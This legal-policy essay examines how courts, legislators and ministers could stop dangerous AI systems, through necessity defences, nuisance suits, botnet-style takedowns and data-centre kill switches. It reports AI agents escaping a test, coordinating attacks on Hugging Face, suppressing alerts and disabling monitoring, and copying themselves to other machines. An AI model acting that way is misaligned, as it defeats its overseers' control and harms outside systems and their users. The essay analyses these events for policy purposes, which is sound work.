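Supporters of a broader defence can point out that imminence is a poor guide to when action is necessary. Paul Robinson, an American scholar of criminal law, gave the example of a ship that springs a slow leak soon after leaving port and whose captain unreasonably refuses to turn back. The ship will not sink for two days, but by then it will be too far out to reach land, so the crew must mutiny now or drown. Similarly, if an AI system could pass a point after which nobody can regain control of it, a rule requiring immediate danger would make people wait too long. The Model Penal Code's necessity defence has no imminence requirement, so dropping the requirement elsewhere would hardly be radical.

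They can also deny that Stop AI was overriding any democratic decision. Congress has not stopped private companies from running a risk of human extinction, but it has never voted to let them. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety group Evitable, told Gazetteer SF that the companies had in effect "put a gun to all of our heads". If the defence were allowed, twelve ordinary citizens, rather than the protesters, would hear the evidence and decide whether the fear and the response were reasonable, as juries do when someone pleads self-defence.

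Opponents reply that when the feared harm is this large, the defence has no limit. With about eight billion people alive, an act that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, and by that calculation would outweigh almost any property crime. The same reasoning would excuse burning the office down, and a jury cannot check a figure like one in a billion. The concern about violence has some practical basis. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that authorities attributed to a former member of Stop AI, and the group itself had warned that he might get a weapon.

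A court also could not easily reserve the defence for people who fear AI. Someone who sincerely believed that AI would soon cure cancer could chain the doors of a regulator that was delaying it, then claim necessity by citing the patients who would otherwise die. Elected legislators exist partly to choose between such forecasts, and voters can remove them. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who wants governments to treat building superintelligence like building a nuclear bomb, told Democracy Now! that the best thing citizens can do is contact their lawmakers. Many people who fear the same outcome as Kaufmyn have also kept to lawful protest. On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

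The opponents have the better argument about blockades, but Robinson's ship example is a good reason to relax the rule on imminence. The crew in it can turn the ship around. A court could ask whether the defendant acted at the last practical chance to prevent the harm, while still requiring that the act was likely to work and that no lawful means would have worked. That would protect an engineer who cuts the power to a model while it is copying itself to computers elsewhere. It would not have protected Kaufmyn, who had other means available. Even if the police had left her chain in place, it would only have kept OpenAI's staff out of an office and would not have stopped any models.

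## Asking a court to stop an AI system

Someone who fears an AI system can ask a judge to order its operator to stop it. Wynd Kaufmyn's necessity defence was weaker because she could have tried this. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and an abatement order requires the defendant to end a nuisance. Asking for either is not a tampering offence, so the claimant risks little beyond legal costs. The main drawback is that going to court takes time. In two cases filed in San Francisco in November 2026, the claimants ask judges to use such orders against the largest AI developers.

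### Who can sue over a public nuisance

Officials bring most public nuisance cases. In California the state attorney general, district attorneys and many city and county lawyers can sue on the public's behalf, and in England the Attorney General or a local council can. They do not need to have suffered a loss themselves. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, its attorney general relied on a power to bring consumer protection and common law claims "in the public interest".

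As with self-help abatement, a private claimant must have suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. A shopkeeper has one if a delivery robot blocks the only ramp into the shop. Hugging Face probably has one, since it had to rebuild machines after OpenAI's agents broke in. Someone who worries that an escaped agent will attack their bank does not have one, because everyone with a bank account could have the same worry.

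The claimant must then prove the nuisance. In California, the defendant must have created or allowed a condition that, for example, endangers health or obstructs the free use of property. The condition must affect a considerable number of people, and its harm must be substantial and outweigh the usefulness of the defendant's conduct.

Judges can act before harm occurs, but they want proof that it is probable. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a chemical waste dump above an abandoned coal mine and made the company dig the waste up. Experts had testified that the ground was likely to sink and let the chemicals escape. The case is a helpful precedent for anyone suing over a dangerous AI system, but probable harm would likely be harder to prove because experts know far less about new AI models than geologists know about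 old mines.

### Three orders and how long they take

A claimant can ask for a temporary restraining order within days, a preliminary injunction within weeks or months, and a permanent injunction after trial. The table gives the California rules.

| Order | Typical wait | What the claimant must show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | A day or more | Serious harm is likely before a fuller hearing | Until that hearing, normally within 15 days if the defendant had no notice |
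| Preliminary injunction | Weeks or months | A likely win at trial, weighed against the harm to each side in the meantime | Until judgment |
| Permanent injunction | Often years | The whole case, on the balance of probabilities | Until a court changes it |

Federal courts use similar stages. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

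In California, a private claimant who wins a preliminary injunction must post a bond to cover the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. The state is exempt, but for an order that halts a large developer's work, a private claimant's bond could be more than any charity owns. An appeal normally suspends an order that requires the defendant to do something new, but not one that only forbids something. OpenAI could therefore appeal to delay an order to build a better monitoring system, but would have to obey an order to stop a particular test during the appeal.

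### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly alleges that OpenAI has created a public nuisance and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. That law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

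The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and testing its models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. About 1,200 agents used a makeshift message board and about 700 of them then attacked, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

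Bonta's broadest allegation is that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents (YAC News, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack*, 2026). The larger number is strong evidence of a pattern because it comes from OpenAI, but it doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious. The state may not know either, since Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to describe them all in detail. He served a subpoena on 30 September and says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

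The nuisance theory concerns the continuing danger more than the attack, which ended in July. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The complaint adds that almost any product or service that relies on a computer could be at risk next time. If a judge accepts this, the nuisance affects a considerable number of people and there is still a danger to abate.

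Earlier cases support both sides. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view and threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that public nuisance does not cover making and selling lawful products, and noted that the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them. That objection is weaker against Bonta's case than it would be against a suit over a chatbot, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and had not sold them to anybody. OpenAI could reply that it had lost control of the agents, but the state is also complaining about that loss of control.

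OpenAI can argue that testing how well models hack is useful, since a developer needs to know what its models can do. The state's best answer is that OpenAI could have learned the same thing from a properly isolated test. The unfair competition claim still looks safer than the nuisance claim. To prove deception, Bonta needs to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. OpenAI's published risk policy called for continuous monitoring, which he says the company never put in place.

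### What California wants the judge to order

The state is asking for an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of profits from the disputed practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The total penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million.

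The injunction is therefore likely to matter more than the penalties. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law costs up to $6,000 a day, which a large company could easily pay. But if an executive refuses to do what the order requires, a judge can also jail them until they comply.

Writing an effective order will be difficult. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That supports the state's case for better monitoring, but an order to monitor agents achieves little if the agents can turn the monitoring off. A ban on running certain tests with an internet connection would be easier to check.

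OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The point about other labs may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent these incidents, but it is a weak legal defence because it also suggests that OpenAI had ample warning.

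Congress could still close this route by shielding AI companies from liability. Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed such a shield in September, telling a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety is to make developers liable for what they build.

### Four nonprofits against five developers

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund filed a much more drastic suit in the same court. The four nonprofits want to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best as of 12 November 2026. They also want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*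 (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of things going very badly at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. OpenAI could dismiss Stuart Russell as alarmist, but a company would have a harder time dismissing its own chief executive that way.

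The nonprofits seem to have chosen the Unfair Competition Law partly because of who may sue under it. A private claimant must have lost money or property, but need not show the special injury that public nuisance requires. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation meets the loss requirement if it spends its own resources responding to a practice that threatens its mission, not counting what it spends on the lawsuit. A charity whose staff spent months helping families or officials deal with AI incidents could probably qualify.

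Their claims vary in strength. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- using AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to create AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- putting advanced AI into use when it could cause a catastrophe
- putting AI into use that breaks into other people's computers
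- putting AI into use that its developer may be unable to contain

The hacking claim is the strongest, because laws against hacking exist and the companies have admitted to several incidents. No American statute forbids companies from developing superintelligence, so to win the claim against developing it, the nonprofits must persuade the judge that the practice is unfair or, as the complaint also argues, a nuisance.

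Hetzscholdt accepts that the evidence of safety problems is substantial but thinks the injunction will be much harder to win. He points out that people use aircraft and medicines without being able to predict them completely, so imperfect understanding of a system does not prove that nobody can control it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* also found lawyers doubtful about suing before a disaster happens. California judges may decline to hear an unfair competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy, as a freeze on five of the world's largest AI developers probably would.

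The freeze would also be hard to enforce. A defendant must be able to tell what an injunction forbids, and "more capable" is a vague test. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking than the one before it. The judge would have to choose a benchmark, and the companies would have a reason to make their models score badly on it.

By 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint, so no response was due before mid-December.

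Other claimants have asked for narrower limits. Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models share human values. This is easier for a judge to grant than an indefinite freeze because it gives OpenAI a way to resume work, but there is no agreed test for whether a model shares human values.

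### A weekend attack and a weekday court

OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Under California's rules, someone who wants a temporary restraining order should normally notify the other side by 10 a.m. on the previous court day. A lawyer who began work on the Saturday would therefore have expected a hearing on Tuesday, the day after the agents' last recorded action. A judge can shorten or waive the notice in an emergency, and the High Court in London keeps a duty judge available at night and at weekends. Even in an emergency, a judge needs evidence and the name of a person or organisation to order.

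Public officials moved far more slowly. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, three weeks after the attack. MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach* reports that they told the company to keep its records and halt certain cybersecurity tests. The letter could not compel OpenAI to comply. Bonta sued 18 weeks after the attack.

Florida's case shows how long even a preliminary ruling can take. On 28 September, its attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). He made the request in an existing lawsuit that included a public nuisance claim. It was still pending on 13 November, more than six weeks later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, dates the pause to after Florida's filing. But according to California's complaint,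 OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, three days before Florida's request, and ended it on 1 October. The request therefore cannot have prompted the pause, though the original lawsuit may have contributed.

A final order takes even longer. Santa Clara County began the lead paint case in 2000, and the companies didn't settle until 2019, for $305 million. Courts are therefore much better suited to stopping the next test than an agent that has already escaped.

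### When the operator is abroad or unknown

For a week, nobody at Hugging Face could have named OpenAI in a lawsuit. American courts let a claimant sue an unidentified "John Doe" and then subpoena a hosting company for the customer's name, and English courts can grant injunctions against "persons unknown". But an unknown operator cannot obey an order it has never seen, and in this case the first name in the hosting company's records would have been an innocent customer's.

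In such cases, it is more useful to seek an order against an intermediary, such as the company that hosts the agent or the registry that controls its internet address. This also helps when the operator is abroad, because foreign courts often enforce American judgments for money but seldom enforce American injunctions, and formally delivering the court papers can take months. An American judge can still cut off a foreign operator that depends on an American cloud company or on a .com address, since the .com registry is in Virginia. If the agent runs on the operator's own computers in a country that ignores the order, the judge can do very little.

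### Switching off criminal networks by court order

For years, courts have authorised companies and police to disable hostile software, usually to stop botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely. In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unidentified defendants over a botnet called Waledac. A federal judge in Virginia secretly ordered the .com registry to disconnect 277 addresses before the operators could move to new ones.

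The closest model for stopping an AI agent is the 2011 operation against Coreflood, a program that stole banking details. The US Justice Department obtained warrants to seize the servers that controlled it and a restraining order that allowed them to be replaced. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a replacement server for instructions, the server sent Coreflood a command to stop running. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command.

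In April 2021, a federal court in Texas let the FBI enter hundreds of privately owned mail servers to delete a backdoor that hackers had left there. The owners did not know beforehand. The FBI relied on a 2016 change to the federal rules on search warrants that lets one judge authorise remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts.

These methods would work best against AI agents that depend on a model running on a known company's servers. Cutting off access to the model would stop every agent that uses it, much as the substitute servers stopped Coreflood. The methods would work badly against an agent that had copied its own model to many computers, because there would be no central server to seize. The police would have to find and clean each machine, and the agent might detect this and move to other computers.

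A court order may also be harder to justify against an escaped AI agent, because the orders against Coreflood and the mail server backdoors depended on suspected crimes by people, and no person may have committed a crime in the agent's case. This may be less of a problem in the first days, since a judge needs only probable cause to issue a warrant and an attack by an AI agent looks much like one by a criminal. The argument for a warrant would weaken once a company admitted that its test had gone wrong, but by then the company should be able to stop the agents itself.

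Takedowns are not fast either. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on mail servers on 2 March 2021, and the FBI did not get its warrant until 9 April. But in a case it filed in 2016 against a Russian hacking group, Microsoft had obtained an order that let a special master, a person the court appoints to help run a case, approve the seizure of further addresses without a new lawsuit. A judge who finds for California could likewise appoint someone with technical knowledge who could order OpenAI to pause a test within hours, subject to the judge's later review. OpenAI would have its hearing after the pause began, as a robotaxi company already does when California's DMV restricts its fleet over an imminent hazard.

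## Giving ministers the power to shut down data centres

A minister with the power to order a shutdown could act faster than a court. In 2026 members of both Houses of Parliament tried to create such a power by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's security rules for the computer systems behind essential services. The government refused, arguing that the same AI models would still be available from abroad. Other parts of the bill would let ministers give security orders to data centre companies anyway, so the amendment's most useful addition was the equipment and practice needed for a quick shutdown.

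### What would count as an emergency

Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, worked on the amendment with the campaign group ControlAI. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored it. The text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), allows the government to make regulations that give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy. The amendment does not itself grant these powers.

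Before using these powers, the minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system, acting by itself or under someone's direction, caused or contributed to a compromise of the security or operation of a computer system covered by the bill. The compromise must also pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or critical infrastructure, serious damage to Britain's defence, security or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

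A minister who feared that a model might become dangerous could therefore not use the clause. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to organisations that run essential services. A model that a company is still testing would usually not qualify. This is a serious gap, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

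ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* states that the clause defines superintelligence and could be the first law to do so. The wording describes AI that could threaten national security by itself, escape human control and "upend international stability", and gives "superintelligent AI" as an example. But this wording appears only in a list of subjects that the minister must cover in a report to Parliament every six months, and it does not affect when the minister may order a shutdown.

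Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, also overstated what the clause would do. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, he wrote that it would help if the government had reason to believe somebody was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. As drafted, the clause would help only if that AI was already widely available and had contributed to a compromise.

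### Equipment, drills and the High Court

The regulations would have to require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, provide a secure channel for the minister to use, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre could not reopen until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

An operator that failed to meet these requirements would commit an offence. The clause does not expressly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order. The regulations could fill this gap by requiring operators to obey the order. They would need to, because the minister's power to directly close premises or switch off systems depends on a reasonable belief that someone has committed the offence or may be about to.

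The High Court would also have a limited role. If the minister used those direct powers, the operator would receive written reasons and could ask the court to confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or to order compensation. The clause requires notice only of action that the minister has already taken, although Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown. An operator that obeyed an order would have no right under the clause to go to court. It could still seek judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision, but its computers would probably be off by then.

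Parliament would hear about each order sooner, because the minister would have to explain it in a report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June 2026, at the bill's report stage, when the whole House of Commons can consider changes. They did not add it to the bill, which passed the Commons that day. The government had comfortable majorities against amendments. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that a proposal for a strategy on dependence on foreign technology lost by 255 votes to 77.

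Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also imposes the duties on companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale and sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison.

Extending the duties to AI companies matters because many data centre operators supply little more than space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers, and often cannot tell what those computers are running. Such an operator could cut the power to a row of machines but could not single out one AI model to shut down.

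The Lords version partly closes the gap over unreleased models. Its definition of an emergency includes any AI system "operating from data centres", whether or not the public can use it. But the minister can order the shutdown only of data centres or of AI systems deployed on a substantial scale. Read literally, this lets a minister facing a dangerous research model shut down the whole data centre but not order the company to stop only that model. The redrafting also left some cross-references pointing to the wrong subsections, so the duty to notify operators refers to the penalties instead of the minister's direct powers.

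Clement-Jones separately proposed a milder power for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Institute could set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems, and require providers to suspend or restrict any that failed to meet the standards. This power would apply when a model's capabilities posed a material risk to essential systems, so officials would not have to wait for an attack. It would have served Miotti's purpose better than the shutdown clause does.

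### The government's refusal

The government rejected the shutdown power in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or someone developed the same thing abroad. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported a blunter version of this objection, that American superintelligence would overwhelm Britain regardless of what Britain switched off.

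A month later, ministers tabled an AI clause of their own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates it to 19 October and describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Detailed regulations would follow after consultation with industry. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems or make them do the testing, and penalise those that refuse. Smith objected that Parliament would have only about a day to scrutinise it.

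The October clause weakens the argument ministers made in September. They evidently think they can impose conditions on a foreign developer whose model a British power company uses. If so, they could also require that developer to be ready to cut off its British service in an emergency.

The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords will consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The two Houses are now settling their remaining differences, and a government with a large Commons majority can usually remove anything it opposes.

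### Orders that ministers could give anyway

Clause 43 of the bill lets the Secretary of State direct companies that the bill regulates, including many data centre operators, to do or stop doing a particular thing. The minister must believe that there is a risk to national security and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The clause does not mention shutting down a data centre, but it seems to allow the minister to order an operator to switch off machines that are attacking the electricity grid.

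These directions could be more secret than Sobel's. An MP noted in committee, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43*, that the minister may withhold reasons and skip consultation on national security grounds, and that a direction overrides any conflicting legal duty. When another MP asked whether some part of Parliament would always be able to scrutinise directions, the minister said yes. But a later letter, quoted in TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), promised to lay directions before Parliament by default, except where national security prevented this.

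Government amendments tabled in August would go further by letting ministers order providers of essential services to remove, disable or modify another company's products, even if that company is abroad. For example, a minister could tell a water company to turn off an American AI model in its control room. The model would no longer control the water company's pumps, but it would keep running for everyone else.

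In a crisis, the government could also use the much wider powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets it make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating or destroying property. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

### The President's power over radio and wires

The closest American power is section 606 of title 47 of the US Code, part of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President close or take over communications facilities in an emergency. It has separate rules for radio and for wires.

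The President may close any radio station after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". Radio stations could include mobile phone masts. Closing the masts would halt many delivery robots and drones, but it would also cut off everyone's mobile phone service. The power covers some other devices that emit radio waves, but only if they are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. It therefore does not cover servers, which emit only faint radio waves and are not suitable for navigation.

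Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The President can use it only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States, so a flood or an industrial accident is not enough. The President may then close "any facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment or hand control to a government department. If the government takes over a facility, it must pay the owner. The power ends six months after the war or threat does. The law also lets Congress end it sooner by a resolution that the President does not sign, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling against similar arrangements makes it doubtful that such a resolution would be valid.

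How far the section reaches into a data centre depends on what the computers there do. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include the "instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to sending a message. That plainly covers the fibre-optic lines into the building and the routers that direct traffic. Computers that answer a chatbot's users are a harder case, because they mainly compute the answers and sending them is secondary. Computers that only train a new model are the hardest to include. A court would probably be reluctant to read a 1942 provision about telegraph and telephone networks as a power to stop computation, especially since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for regulation of great economic importance.

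The President might not need to win that argument. Closing the lines into a data centre would prevent an AI agent inside from attacking anyone outside. The computers would keep running, though, and the agent's developer could continue training it there.

The power over wires would poorly suit an accident such as the attack on Hugging Face, since an American company's failed test is hard to call a threat of war. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a more specific law, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the Senate blocked it. A single senator can block a unanimous consent request by objecting, so this is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

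| | Sobel's clause | Clause 43 directions | Section 606, wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | A risk to national security | A proclaimed war or threat of war |
| What it could stop | Data centres and widely available AI systems | Probably machines or services that a regulated company controls | Communication lines and equipment, and perhaps some servers |
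| Preparation | Equipment, a secure channel and drills | Only what a direction requires | None |
| Reporting to legislators | Within seven days | By default, with a security exception | No fixed deadline |

### Why create the power in advance?

Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts", and said the gap between such threats and Britain's preparations was untenable. Clement-Jones described his version as a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

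The case for acting early is stronger for the drills than for the legal power. Ministers could draft emergency regulations overnight, but they could not fit new switches in dozens of buildings or train the night staff to use them that quickly. Even OpenAI needed nine days to stop all its agents in July. A company that had rehearsed a shutdown would at least know before an emergency which systems it could not find. Montana legislators considered a shutdown requirement for AI-controlled infrastructure but dropped it.

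### Models hosted abroad

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about advanced AI, sided with the British government on this point. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports his view that one country's switch cannot work without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure.

The sponsors reply that some dangerous systems will be in Britain. Miotti argued that the clause would help when someone used British data centres to launch cyberattacks, and that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot stop a threat on its own territory. Sobel told the Commons that having data centres in the country allows the government to regulate them.

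The power to shut down data centres works well against ordinary attacks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through a bystander's application hosted by a cloud company, and a country can usefully shut down such an application in its own territory even if the model runs elsewhere. The power would work poorly against superintelligence. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of its own making general-purpose models, so the first superintelligent system is unlikely to run only on British computers.

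Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords' proposal but told ITPro that it solved only half the problem. He thinks dependence on foreign technology already lets other countries shut off British services. His company would profit if the government bought more British technology, but the concern is real. In the June debate, Dame Chi Onwurah cited the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

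### Hospitals in the same building

Hospitals and emergency services share data centres with other customers, which is partly why the buildings have protected status. A minister who closed one to stop an AI system could therefore cause the "large-scale disruption" that the power is meant to prevent. Sobel noted that most of the country's data centres are in Greater London, so closing several at once could affect much of the economy.

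The sponsors' clause offers some protection by letting the minister shut down an AI system without shutting down the whole data centre. But it does not require the minister to choose the less damaging option, whereas a clause 43 direction must be proportionate. Adding the same requirement to the shutdown power would be simple. The drills should also identify which customers would lose service and which have backups, since nobody could work that out during an attack.

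### Political misuse

Governments have used powers over communications against their opponents. Egypt cut off almost all internet access for about five days during the protests of January 2011. A British minister could not easily use Sobel's clause to silence a newspaper, because the clause requires a compromised computer system and a catastrophic risk. But the minister decides whether both conditions are met, and an AI system need only have "contributed to" the compromise. Since the clause defines an AI system broadly enough to include a spam filter, the requirement that AI be involved would exclude few large incidents.

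The seven-day report and the debate are worthwhile safeguards, stronger than those for clause 43 directions. But the clause sets no expiry date for a shutdown order. Even the Civil Contingencies Act, which gives far broader powers, makes ministers return to Parliament within days. A shutdown order that lapsed after a week unless both Houses renewed it would still deal with an emergency, and would be much less useful to a government that wanted to keep a critic offline.

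### An off switch that attackers could use

A switch that can turn off a country's data centres is an attractive target. In the June debate, the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said that Norway and Denmark had discovered "kill switches" in hundreds of buses imported from China. Norwegian tests had in fact found that the manufacturer had remote access for updating the buses' software, which it could in theory use to stop them. The danger is much the same, since anyone who gains control of access that can stop a machine can use it to do so.

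The sponsors' clause requires secure channels and exercises in receiving orders safely. That may not be enough if the minister's order operates the switches automatically, because an attacker with one stolen password could shut down every data centre in the country. If the order instead goes to a trained person who checks it and cuts the power by hand, an attacker has to deceive someone at each site separately. The clause permits either arrangement, and the regulations should rule out the automatic one.

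Checking that the order is genuine delays the shutdown by perhaps a few minutes, but forged messages are a real problem. In a survey for the email company Exclaimer, reported by Business Quarter, 46% of British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine.

### An attack on the water supply at 3 a.m.

Suppose AI agents running in a London data centre start shutting down pumps at several water companies. The agents are built on an American model that millions of British people can also use, so Sobel's clause would apply if the minister had reasonable grounds to fear widespread loss of water supply.

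An official would wake the minister, who would send the operator an order through the secure channel. If the operator rents computing power by the hour, it could probably identify the customer's account and suspend it. If it only rents out floor space, it might have to cut the power to a whole row of machines. A company that had practised could do this in minutes, but without practice, staff might spend the first hour checking whether the order was real.

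The water companies should meanwhile disconnect the affected pumps from the network and run them by hand, which they can do without an order. The minister should also telephone the developer in California, because the agents could move to a data centre in another country, where the minister has no authority. No British official could cut off the agents' access to the model from London, but the developer could, and that would stop them everywhere.

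## Montana's Right to Compute Act and its dropped shutdown rule

In January 2025 a Montana senator proposed a bill requiring anyone running AI in critical infrastructure to be able to switch it off. The bill became law in April as the Right to Compute Act, without that requirement. The act mainly limits what state and local government may do to people who own or use computers. It could make some official shutdown orders harder to defend in court, but it creates no penalty for a private person who disables a machine.

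### From an off switch to a written policy

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican who had already won passage of a law protecting Bitcoin miners, sponsored the bill. According to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, it came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana. The first version, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), required the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the AI system, to be able to disable the AI's control of the facility and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, the deployer had to consider what the shutdown might disrupt.

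The dropped rule would not have given anyone outside the company a right to use the shutdown switch. But a company that had installed one and practised using it could at least have obeyed an order to stop.

| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any that controls critical infrastructure | Only those that make or substantially shape a "consequential decision", with many exceptions |
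| Main duty | Be able to disable the AI and return to human control | Develop a reasonable risk management policy |
| Running without the AI | Fallback plan, reviewed and tested every year | No requirement |
| Related ground for limiting computing | Ensuring that AI-run facilities can be shut down | Ensuring that they develop a policy |

The requirement that replaced the shutdown rule is much weaker. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only that the policy be reasonable and consider recognised guidance, such as the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The duty to write it begins after the company deploys the system and has no deadline, so a power company could put an AI system in control of its turbines and write the policy months later. The act sets no penalty for never writing one. It also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently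 a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

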